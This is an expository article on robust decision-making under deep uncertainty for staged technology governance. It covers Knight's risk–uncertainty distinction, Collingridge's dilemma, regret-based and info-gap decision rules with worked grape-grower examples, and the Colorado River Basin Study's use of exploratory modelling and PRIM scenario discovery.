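# Robust decision-making under deep uncertainty for staged technology governance

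## What is deep uncertainty, and why does it change how a policy should be chosen?

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a branch of policy analysis for choices that people must make before they know, or can agree on, the facts that would settle them. Its methods apply to long-lived commitments such as water supply, climate policy and the regulation of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). In these fields, governments often have to act while experts still disagree about how fast conditions will change, what a remedy will cost and how much harm inaction will cause.

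A government usually has three options for a new technology. It can impose strict rules now, which will be a needless burden if the technology proves harmless. It can wait for better evidence and risk much greater losses if the harm arrives first. Or it can take a partial step, such as a reporting duty or a limit on the largest projects, which it can later extend or withdraw. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) observed in *Shaping the Future* that people facing uncertainty often end up doing nothing, or taking steps that worsen the long-term outlook. Whether the partial step is the right choice depends on the kind of uncertainty the government faces, and on whether it will really be able to extend or withdraw the measure later.

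### Known odds, disputed odds and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones. Knight pointed out that a business that knows such odds can convert its losses into a fixed cost. He used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that nobody can form a group of similar instances to count.

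Knight also conceded that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue. He wrote that a person facing a one-off choice turns an opinion into odds, as a number of successes in a given number of trials, and feels the same about them as about any other odds. On this view, a minister who decides once about one technology should simply estimate the probability of harm and act on the estimate.

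But a public decision rarely rests on a single estimate. As an invented example, suppose strict rules cost 10 whatever happens, while waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless and 100 if it is harmful. A partial step costs 3 if the technology is harmless and 25 if it is harmful, because some damage occurs before the rules tighten. Three experts put the probability of harm at 1%, 10% and 40%. The expected costs of each option under these estimates are as follows.

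| Probability of harm | Strict rules now | Wait | Partial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 11.8 |

The optimist recommends waiting, the pessimist recommends strict rules, and the expert in between recommends the partial step. Averaging their odds gives 17%, a number that none of them believes. It is more useful to ask how far the odds would have to move to change the recommendation. The partial step has the lowest expected cost at any probability of harm between about 4% and 32%. Even outside that range, its expected cost by each expert's odds is at most 2.2 higher than that of the course that expert prefers. The difference could be 30 for the pessimist under waiting and 9 for the optimist under strict rules. The partial step is in this sense a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably over a wide range of states of the world (complete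 ways in which the unresolved facts could turn out). Analysts have several rules for comparing strategies in this way, many of them based on regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best available one would have achieved.

The three experts at least agreed about the possible outcomes and their costs, but deep uncertainty usually goes further. The standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. It applies the term to decisions in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, "and/or" how to value them. Read literally, the "and/or" means that disputed odds are enough on their own, but in the harder cases all three are in dispute. Regulators may not know whether a licensing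 rule would prevent dangerous uses of a technology or merely move them abroad, and they may have no agreed odds for either result. They may also disagree, in a way that data cannot settle, about how much everyday benefit a country should give up to avoid a rare disaster.

Knight conceded that one person can always produce a probability. But Lempert and colleagues argue that such subjective probabilities represent human knowledge poorly when a problem contains many interdependent uncertainties, and other parties do not have to accept one party's number.

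### Predicting first, or testing the plan first

In conventional policy analysis, analysts build a model, attach probabilities to its uncertain inputs and recommend the option with the best expected result. The recommendation is only as good as the forecast, and long-range forecasts have a mixed record. For the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago in 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. Lempert and colleagues recount that one foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the 74 predicted reasonably well, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones would.

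Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed, starts with a proposed plan rather than a prediction. Analysts use a computer to search for plausible futures in which the plan fails. Planners then know what they have to repair, and if a wide search finds no failures, the case for the plan is stronger. The parties do not need to agree on which future is most likely, so the method suits disputes between people with different expectations. The search cannot expose a failure in a future that nobody included, so Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to err on the side of keeping futures that may later prove implausible. This is sensible advice, but the search is still limited by the analysts' models and imagination.

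Prediction remains the better basis for many decisions. An aircraft designer works with simulations that engineers can validate against established standards, and a fire insurer can draw on decades of claims. Giving every conceivable future equal attention in such cases would throw away good information. Even for deeply uncertain problems, probabilities can become useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. Prediction also suits decisions that are easy to correct. A city that runs too few buses on a route can change the timetable next season, so it can rely on a best guess.

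The methods have several origins. By 1972, operations researchers were writing about robustness as a planning criterion. RAND's work drew on 1980s arguments over combat simulations that even their advocates would not defend as forecasts, and on a technique from the early 1990s that helped the US Army find the weak assumptions in its plans after the Cold War. An early application to climate policy followed in 1996, and water planning later became one of the methods' main uses.

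### Robust, flexible, reversible and adaptive

Robustness, flexibility, reversibility and adaptiveness are different properties, and a plan can have one without the others. Advocates of a partial step may nevertheless use the terms interchangeably.

A bridge is robust because engineers design it to stand, unchanged, through a wide range of storms and earthquakes. It is hardly flexible, since a bridge in the wrong place has few other uses, and reversing the decision to build it would mean losing most of the money.

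A plan is flexible if it leaves several useful courses open for later. For example, a household that installs a boiler able to burn either gas or oil can switch between fuels, though such a boiler usually costs more than a simpler one. The purchase is not reversible, because the household can't get its money back once the boiler is installed. It is adaptive only if somebody watches fuel prices and switches fuels when they change.

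A step is reversible if people can undo it quickly and without losing much. A shopper who keeps the receipt for a winter coat has made a reversible purchase. The choice is not robust, because the coat may be wrong for most of the year's weather, but the receipt limits how much money the shopper can lose.

An adaptive plan includes from the start a way to change in response to new information. For example, a doctor may prescribe a low dose, order a blood test after six weeks, and decide in advance which result would call for a higher dose. Such a plan can still include irreversible steps, such as surgery after a bad result.

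The properties often support one another. According to Lempert and colleagues, robust strategies are often adaptive because a plan that changes with events can cope with a wider range of them than a fixed plan can. Popper and colleagues give the example of a climate policy with a "safety valve", which secures cuts in emissions but stops them from becoming too expensive. But adaptation does not guarantee robustness. If the doctor's test measures the wrong thing, or the result comes back after the patient has collapsed, the plan fails even though it was designed to adapt. Policies that change course at preset triggers face the same two problems.

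### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for staging

Reversibility matters especially for new technologies, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harmful effects takes both knowledge of those effects and the ability to change the technology, and people seldom have both at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the best-known statement of the problem, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Early on, nobody understands the technology's effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

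Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have anticipated air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. These effects are now obvious, but change is hard because so much else has come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies, including nuclear power: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He also described how forecasts can deepen entrenchment. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand and build for it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows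 as the planners had assumed.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and its costs are small and soon removed. Genus and Stirling stress that he even thought societies ought to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

Staged governance, in which the strictness of rules changes in steps when stated conditions are met, applies the same idea to regulation and tries to ease both sides of the dilemma. The first stage begins while the technology is still easy to steer, and it does little harm if the worry proves groundless. It can also produce knowledge, for example through reports and inspections. The stricter stages begin only when there is evidence for them, but legislators can prepare the legal powers and institutions beforehand, so that regulators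 do not have to start from nothing once the technology has powerful defenders.

Croy's objection to Collingridge applies equally to staging. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Counting the options that remain open does not help either, since every decision closes some and opens others, and judging which are worth having requires foresight. If ignorance were total, Croy argues, there would be no reason to prefer a correctable path to any other. When time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be more reasonable.

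The objection is sound against the claim that correctability can replace prediction altogether. It is weaker against the methods described above, which don't need a single best forecast but still need plausible ranges for costs and harms. Croy himself places many, perhaps most, technologies between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, where people often have such a range.

The historical record also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than its strongest statement implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. A new machine may cause harm through familiar flows of energy and materials, which scientists can trace before they fully understand the machine. The danger from nuclear power and civil aviation is harder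 to calculate, but competent organisations operate these systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is newly identified, where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the capability is diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI is diffuse and hard to define, and much of its potential harm depends on how people use it, so the earlier successes may be a poor guide to it.

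According to the same article, regulation has tended to lag behind a technology and catch up later, which counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss occurs in the meantime. Staging depends on a similar condition, and in particular on the lead time, the interval between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Suppose the second stage in the earlier example arrives late, so the partial step costs 70 instead of 25 when the technology is harmful. For the expert who put the odds of harm at 10%, the three courses now have almost the same expected cost. The expert who put them at 40% expects the partial step to cost about 30, three times the cost of strict rules from the start.

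## Which rule should pick a strategy when the odds are disputed?

When experts dispute the odds, an official still has to pick one strategy, and two reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Some rules need a probability for every state of the world, while others need only a list of the states and what each strategy would achieve in each one.

### The rules and their formulas

Suppose that analysts have worked out the payoff v(a, s) of every strategy a in every state s. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, where they have one, and let m(s) be the best payoff that any strategy on their list achieves in that state. The regret of a strategy is then

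r(a, s) = m(s) − v(a, s).

| Rule | Choose the strategy a with | Needs odds? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the largest Σ p(s) v(a, s) | Yes |
| Maximin | the largest worst payoff, min over s of v(a, s) | No |
| Minimax regret | the smallest worst regret, max over s of r(a, s) | No |
| Expected regret | the smallest Σ p(s) r(a, s) | Yes |
| Satisficing | the most states in which v(a, s) ≥ t, where t is a set standard | No |

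Expected regret looks like a separate rule, but it always picks the same strategy as expected value. The proof takes two lines:

Σ p(s) r(a, s) = Σ p(s) m(s) − Σ p(s) v(a, s).

The term Σ p(s) m(s) is the same for every strategy a, so the strategy with the smallest expected regret also has the largest expected value.

Regret therefore changes the choice only when people judge strategies by their worst case instead of an average. It does so by subtracting costs that no strategy can avoid. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains the problem such costs cause for maximin. If every option does badly in one scenario, maximin picks whichever is slightly less bad there, even if it does much worse everywhere else. A planner of British power stations, for example, could end up basing the choice on the scenario in which the country also has to pay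 for a hydrogen network, although the power stations have no effect on that bill.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343. Minimax regret gave 0.329, close to the lowest possible average of 0.325, but it may do worse when one scenario is much less likely than the other.

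### The grape growers' choice

Growers of Thompson Seedless grapes in California can dry their crop into raisins or sell it for wine. Raisins dry in the open, where rain can ruin them, and growers have to choose before they know the weather or the prices. The thesis *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Transition Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Phathanapirom, 2014) adapts this example from Halter and Dean (1971) before applying regret rules to reprocessing plants. The profits below are in dollars per acre, and the regrets are calculated from them.

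| State of the world | Odds | Raisins | Wine | Regret of raisins | Regret of wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices favour raisins, no rain | 0.42 | 60.20 | 18.50 | 0 | 41.70 |
| Prices favour raisins, rain | 0.32 | −3.88 | 14.80 | 18.68 | 0 |
| Prices favour wine, no rain | 0.21 | 28.00 | 41.96 | 13.96 | 0 |
| Prices favour wine, rain | 0.05 | −23.20 | 33.57 | 56.77 | 0 |

Phathanapirom recommends raisins because their expected profit is higher, at $28.76 against about $23.00 for wine. Their expected regret is also lower, at $11.75 against $17.51. This $5.77 gap in regret equals the gap in expected profit, as the proof shows it must.

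Both rules that ignore the odds pick wine. Its worst profit is $14.80, while raisins can lose $23.20. Its largest regret is $41.70, against $56.77 for raisins. The $56.77 regret occurs in a state that the growers give a 5% chance, and minimax regret would still pick wine if that chance were one in a million.

The satisficing choice depends on the standard. If a grower needs $10 an acre to stay in business, wine meets the standard in all four states and raisins in only two. At $20, each crop meets it in two states. At $45, only raisins meet it, and only in one state.

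A grower with thirty seasons ahead and good records has little reason to give up $5.77 an acre every year. But if the records are wrong, and the chance of the worst state is about 14% rather than 5%, the two crops have equal expected profits, assuming the chances of the other states are proportionally lower. So the case for raisins depends on being fairly sure that rain and high wine prices seldom come together.

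Minimax regret does not always favour the cautious middle course either. In the earlier invented example, strict rules cost 10 either way, waiting costs 0 or 100, and a partial step costs 3 or 25. The largest regret is 10 for strict rules, 15 for the partial step and 90 for waiting. Minimax regret therefore picks strict rules, although the partial step was close to the best course under every expert's odds.

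### An option nobody picks can change the decision

A more basic complaint about minimax regret is that its choice between two strategies can depend on which other strategies are available. If the rule picks X over Y, adding Z can make it pick Y instead, even though Z is not chosen.

| Strategy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
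| X | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Z | −1 | 12 | – | 9 |

Under minimax regret, adding Z switches the planner's choice from X to Y, even though the payoffs of X and Y haven't changed and Z isn't chosen. Z raises the best achievable payoff in state 2 from 4 to 12, so the regret from X, which pays 0 there, also rises from 4 to 12. Most people expect that an unchosen option should not affect the choice among the others, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected value and maximin both satisfy it, but minimax regret does not. Minimax regret can even produce a circle when a planner compares options in pairs, with Y beating X, Z beating Y and X beating Z.

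This matters in practice because the people who propose options often have a stake in the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in even one scenario, somebody can invent another option that makes the first one the minimax regret choice. Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to select network projects each year, and firms could gain from adding such an option. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner using minimax regret considers projects X, Y and Z, whose costs simply add up, and should build only Y. If Z drops out, the planner should build both X and Y, even though the planner would not have built Z anyway.

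Defenders reply that minimax regret obeys a weaker and more sensible condition. An added option cannot change the choice among the existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derives the rule from axioms that include this condition, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on the same condition. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that it protects the rule from the decoy effect, in which a shop makes one product more attractive by placing a plainly inferior one beside it. Z, by contrast, is by far the best strategy in state 2, so on this view it gives the planner relevant information: that a payoff of 12 was achievable.

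That is a fair answer when Z is a real option. It does not help against manipulation, because the option added in Anderson and Zachary's proof is also the best one in a single scenario. A lobbyist needs only to propose an option that promises excellent results in one future and terrible results in the rest. Officials can guard against this by checking that every option is feasible before calculating regrets. They can also measure regret against the median option instead of the best one, which blocks this particular construction. But no regret-based rule can avoid the problem entirely. Anderson and Zachary show that when there are at least three options, any continuous regret rule that ignores irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected cost for some set of odds.

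The minimax answer also depends on which scenarios the study includes. If a planner is choosing a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and costs are convex in that quantity, at most two scenarios determine the answer, even if the study contains fifty. With n quantities, the number is at most n + 1. A planner who uses minimax does not have to choose arbitrary odds, but the result may depend on an equally arbitrary decision to include one extreme scenario.

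### Info-gap theory and the doubtful estimate

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. Analysts set a minimum standard t, then widen the range of values around the estimate until its worst value would push the plan below t. The robustness of plan a is the largest distance h for which v(a, u) ≥ t at every value u within h of the estimate. The rule is to choose the plan with the largest h.

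The growers can treat the 5% chance of the worst state as their estimate and adjust the other odds in proportion when that chance changes. If they require an expected profit of $20 an acre, raisins meet the requirement until the chance reaches about 21%, so the estimate can be 16 percentage points too low. Wine meets it whatever the chance is, so wine is more robust. A higher required profit leaves less room for error and can reverse the choice. At $25, raisins still meet the requirement up to about 12%, but wine fails even if the estimate is right.

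In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue that when people don't know the probabilities, they should look for the option that gives a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. They recommend this as a norm of rational choice, and argue that trying to maximise utility then may be self-deceptive.

But info-gap analysis does not examine the widest set of circumstances. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that it searches outwards from an estimate that even its supporters say may be badly wrong. Suppose a quantity could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000, and the best estimate is 100. Plan A works from 80 to 120, and plan B works from 90 to 900. The nearest failure is 20 away for A and only 10 away for B, so the info-gap rule picks A, even though B works over 81% of the range and A over only 4%.

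Ben-Haim's supporters can answer that the estimate is the best one available, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be. They also note that a worst-case search over an unlimited range would find an unlimited loss for every plan. These replies justify using info-gap analysis to test how sensitive a plan is to moderate errors, but not to guide decisions when nobody trusts the estimate. Other robust methods have a related weakness. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), many researchers start from a model with strong assumptions and relax them only modestly, without saying whether the enlarged model covers everything they consider possible.

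### The case for and against robust satisficing

Analysts can avoid depending on one estimate by choosing the strategy that performs acceptably in the most futures. Advocates of Robust Decision Making tend to recommend this rule, called robust satisficing. Analysts can also apply it to sets of odds, by collecting every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out and choosing the strategy whose expected result is acceptable under the largest share of them.

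*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether this is a sound principle or only a convenient habit. The case for it begins with a weakness in its rival, which is to maximise expected value using a best guess at the probabilities, as the philosopher John Broome advises governments to do on climate change. A policy that is best by that guess may be disastrous under other odds that fit the evidence equally well, and the calculation does not show this. Some alternatives give the worst odds too much weight. Ranking policies by their lowest expected value considers only the most pessimistic odds, so a policy that does much better under all the moderate ones can lose because it does very slightly worse at the extreme.

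Mogensen and Thorstad explain why a strategy should be acceptable under many distributions, rather than the best under many, by comparing the distributions to voters. If 60% of voters favour a carbon tax combined with a subsidy, 40% favour a tax alone, and each names one favourite, the combined policy wins. But if it is split into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where voters back every option they find acceptable, so the split does no harm.

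The comparison works only if "acceptable" means a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per head. Studies using Robust Decision Making usually define it as low regret instead. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because leaders want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. But low regret depends on which other strategies are being compared, which brings back the menu problem. Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret. Their argument for a fixed standard is persuasive where the aim is to avoid disaster, but weaker for ordinary trade-offs, where any particular cut-off is hard to defend.

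The main objection to robust satisficing is that it may be a form of expected-value maximisation. Counting the states in which a strategy succeeds gives the same ranking as assigning every state equal odds, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, and calculating the expected score. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972, when they proposed a robustness criterion for planning. The ranking also depends on how analysts divide up the states. At a standard of $20, raisins and wine succeed in two states each. If somebody splits "prices favour raisins, no rain" into a hot version and a mild one with the same profits, raisins succeed in three states out of five and wine in two, so raisins rank higher even though nothing about the weather has changed.

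Counting probability distributions instead of states seems to require assigning odds to the distributions themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that these odds combine with the odds within each distribution to give a single set. For example, someone who thinks the right chance of rain is equally likely to be 20% or 40% in effect believes the chance is 30%.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defence that applies only to distributions. A measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is true. Where evidence is thin, there may be no uniquely correct distribution, and the whole set then represents what a reasonable person should believe. A count over its members therefore does not implicitly assign each one a probability of being correct. They doubt that everyone will accept this, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities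 as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The defence fails for states of the world, because exactly one state will turn out to be real.

In its most common form, then, robust satisficing does rely on equal odds. But it treats a narrow miss and a ruinous loss as the same failure, so it does not simply approximate the expected value of the payoffs. We cannot yet judge from results whether it works, because the methods are recent and the long-term policies they are meant to improve are still under way. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict, and they note that other voting methods might do better than approval voting.

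### Can one always assign odds?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think most of this effort is unnecessary. Knight conceded that one person can always produce odds, and Bayesians would have that person update them as evidence arrives. Savage gave this view a mathematical basis in 1954 by proving that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of odds. A rule that implies no odds must sometimes break one of these conditions.

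Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost or regret can mean choosing one that no odds would justify. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, three options have costs of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) across three scenarios. Both rules pick the first option, but a coin toss between the other two has a lower expected cost in every scenario (2.5, 2.5 and 1).

The theorem has limits as a guide to public planning. Savage's version requires infinitely many scenarios, and many later versions assume that the planner can compare lotteries between actions, such as building a power line with probability one half. More importantly, the theorem shows that a consistent chooser has some set of odds, but it does not show which odds the evidence supports, so two consistent people can hold very different odds.

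One reply to the Bayesian is therefore to state the odds only as precisely as the evidence allows. Analysts can give a range or an ordering instead of a single number, such as that an extreme scenario is less likely than the central one it departs from. Anderson and Zachary minimise the highest expected cost over all the odds that meet such conditions. This is the ordinary worst-case rule if there are no conditions, and the expected-cost rule if the conditions leave only one distribution. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, likewise favours a Bayesian analysis with bounds on the probabilities.

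The grape example illustrates the middle ground. Suppose the growers can say only that the chance of the worst state is between 5% and 10%, with the other odds kept in proportion. The lowest expected profit is then $26.03 for raisins and $23.00 for wine, so raisins are the better choice even by this cautious test. If the chance could be as high as 20%, the lowest expected profit from raisins falls to $20.56, and wine becomes the better choice. The growers can therefore choose without an exact probability if they have enough evidence to decide whether 20% is credible.

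The other reply is that Savage's conditions describe one person, but a parliament or a panel of experts has no single set of beliefs. Manski (2026) observes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions tend to provoke sharp disputes. He criticises "dueling certitudes", in which researchers with different assumptions publish exact but contradictory predictions. A group may be able to base a decision on a range that all its members accept, even when they can't agree on a single number within it.

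The three experts from the earlier example put the chance of harm at 1%, 10% and 40%. An official could calculate each strategy's expected regret under each expert's odds, then choose the strategy whose highest figure is smallest. The highest figure is 7.8 for the partial step, 9.9 for strict rules and 36 for waiting, so the official would choose the partial step. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) extends the rule to give some odds more weight than others. An official who gave the pessimist the full weight of 1 would switch to strict rules if the optimist's weight were below about 0.79 and the middle expert's below about 0.87.

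This rule still has the menu problem. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player who uses it and is indifferent between three actions, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third becomes unavailable. Choosing the strategy whose highest expected cost is lowest avoids this problem, but it bases the decision on the pessimist's odds. The highest expected costs are 10 for strict rules, 11.8 for the partial step and 40 for waiting.

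Whichever decision rule officials adopt, they can work out the odds that would justify its choice. An official who prefers strict rules on grounds of minimax regret should be ready to argue that the chance of harm is above about 32%, where strict rules begin to have the lowest expected cost, or to explain why a large loss deserves more weight than its listed cost.

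## How does a Robust Decision Making study work?

Robust Decision Making (RDM) can help analysts improve a list of strategies as well as choose from it, whereas a decision rule can only choose. Analysts simulate the strategies in hundreds or thousands of futures, find where they fail, and use those failures to design better ones. A "future" here is a state of the world as represented in a computer model, with one value for each uncertain input.

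A study usually has five steps:

1. The parties frame the decision.
2. Analysts run candidate strategies through a model in many futures.
3. They look for the conditions that make each strategy fail.
4. The parties compare the trade-offs between strategies.
5. They revise the strategies, add futures and repeat the process.

One of the largest public examples is the Colorado River Basin Study, which the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began in 2010 and published in 2012. The river supplies nearly 40 million people. A 1922 compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) to four upstream states, the Upper Basin, and the same amount to three downstream states, the Lower Basin. The negotiators relied on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental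 Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. Since 2000, water use has exceeded the inflow in most years.

### Framing the decision

Stakeholders and analysts first sort the parts of the problem into four groups, known by the letters XLRM. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which are outside the decision-makers' control, and L for policy levers, the actions they can take. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually represented by a simulation model. M stands for measures of success. The table below shows a simplified version for the Colorado study.

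| Group | Colorado River Basin Study |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | River flow, future demand for water, how the reservoirs will operate |
| L: levers | Urban and farm conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and other projects |
| R: relationships | Reclamation's simulation model of the river and its 12 reservoirs, month by month from 2012 to 2060 |
| M: measures | Upper Basin: an average flow to the Lower Basin of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. Lower Basin: a water level in Lake Mead above 1,000 feet. Also hydropower, ecosystems and recreation |

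The table helps people with different expectations work on the same problem. A farmer who expects the drought to end and a city engineer who expects it to worsen can both put their forecasts under X. They still have to agree on what counts as failure, or at least keep their separate measures side by side. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the variety of priorities in the basin, the unexpected length of the drought and the wide range of projected flows as reasons to call the basin's future deeply uncertain.

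### Running strategies through many futures

RDM uses what Steven Bankes, then at RAND, called exploratory modelling, which traces the consequences of many different assumptions without treating any one set as correct. In 1993 he distinguished it from consolidative modelling, which gathers the known facts into a single model that can stand in for the real system once engineers have validated it.

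For the Colorado River, analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operations, making 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. The first strategy they tested, current management, failed to meet the water delivery goals of both basins in many of the futures.

No study can cover every combination of input values, since thirty inputs with only two possible values each would produce more than a billion. When David Robalino and Robert Lempert studied carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 2000, their model had thirty uncertain inputs, so they used a search algorithm to pick a varied sample of 1,611 futures. All of them reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

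### Finding the conditions for failure

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. Planners need this description because they can't tell what to guard against just from learning that a strategy failed in thousands of futures. The usual algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

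PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. Each side of the box is the highest or lowest value of one input. The algorithm tries cutting a thin slice off each side, then removes the slice with the smallest share of failures. As it repeats this, the share of failures in the remaining box rises. It is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time, which limits the damage from one poor cut.

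A box has two measures, coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains, and density is the share of the futures in the box that are failures.

Suppose analysts test a water plan in 100 futures, one for each combination of ten levels of river flow (1 is the driest) and ten levels of demand (10 is the highest). The plan fails whenever the demand level is more than twice the flow level, which happens in 20 futures. The analysts don't know this rule and see only which futures the plan fails in. PRIM first removes the six wettest flow levels and the two lowest demand levels, which contain no failures. It then removes flow level 4 and demand levels 3 and 4, which contain few failures.

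| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Flow 1–4, demand 3–10 | 32 | 20 | 100% | 63% |
| Flow 1–3, demand 5–10 | 18 | 16 | 80% | 89% |
| Flow 1–2, demand 5–10 | 12 | 12 | 60% | 100% |

PRIM produces the sequence of boxes, and people choose one. Many planners would pick the third, because it captures most of the failures and can be described briefly as low flow with moderate to high demand. It misses four failures and includes two futures in which the plan works. The last box contains only failures but misses eight of them.

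A box fits poorly here because the true boundary between success and failure runs diagonally. Analysts can improve the fit by searching on combinations of inputs, such as demand relative to flow, but these combinations are often harder to explain to the people who use the result.

In the Colorado study, the Lower Basin was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. In the warmer climates that the models projected, this could happen even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. The study team named the condition Low Historical Supply because it had happened before. The Upper Basin's main vulnerability, Declining Supply, appeared only in the climate projections, so planners who relied on the historical record would have missed it.

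### Comparing and revising strategies

The stakeholders then put together four portfolios of projects. Portfolio B focused on reliable supply and portfolio C on the environment. Portfolio A contained every project in B or C, while portfolio D contained only the projects in both. The model treated each portfolio as an adaptive strategy. Every year a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the two main reservoirs, and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, the manager started the next project on the portfolio's list, which ran from most to least cost-effective.

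In the Declining Supply futures, portfolios A and B left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Portfolio C protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. Portfolio D limited costs and controversy but had less potential to prevent shortages. The study did not identify a best portfolio, because the choice depended on how much the states would pay for reliability.

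Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later compared these adaptive strategies with two fixed ones. Current management had high regret in dry futures because it built too little, while carrying out every project had high regret in wet futures because most of the money was wasted. The adaptive strategies did better across the whole range, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that planners would probably need more radical measures than the listed projects, such as new water markets and pricing, if they put the chance of the most severe decline in supply at about 30% or more. They can then limit their debate about odds to whether that chance is above or below 30%.

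Robalino and Lempert's climate study ended in a similar way. A carbon tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise a tax combined with subsidies did better, and where the combination did worse than the tax alone, the difference was small. They had compared the policies on only a handful of the thirty inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others for a future that would overturn the conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This kind of search is a more demanding test than rerunning the model with a few inputs changed, but it still covers only the futures the model can produce.

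### Searching for strategies by computer

A study that starts from a list of proposals may never consider the best strategy. Many-objective RDM, which Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate candidate strategies. Analysts specify what can vary, such as the reservoir level at which a city restricts water use and the size of the restriction. The algorithm creates a batch of strategies at random, simulates them and compares the results on every measure of success.

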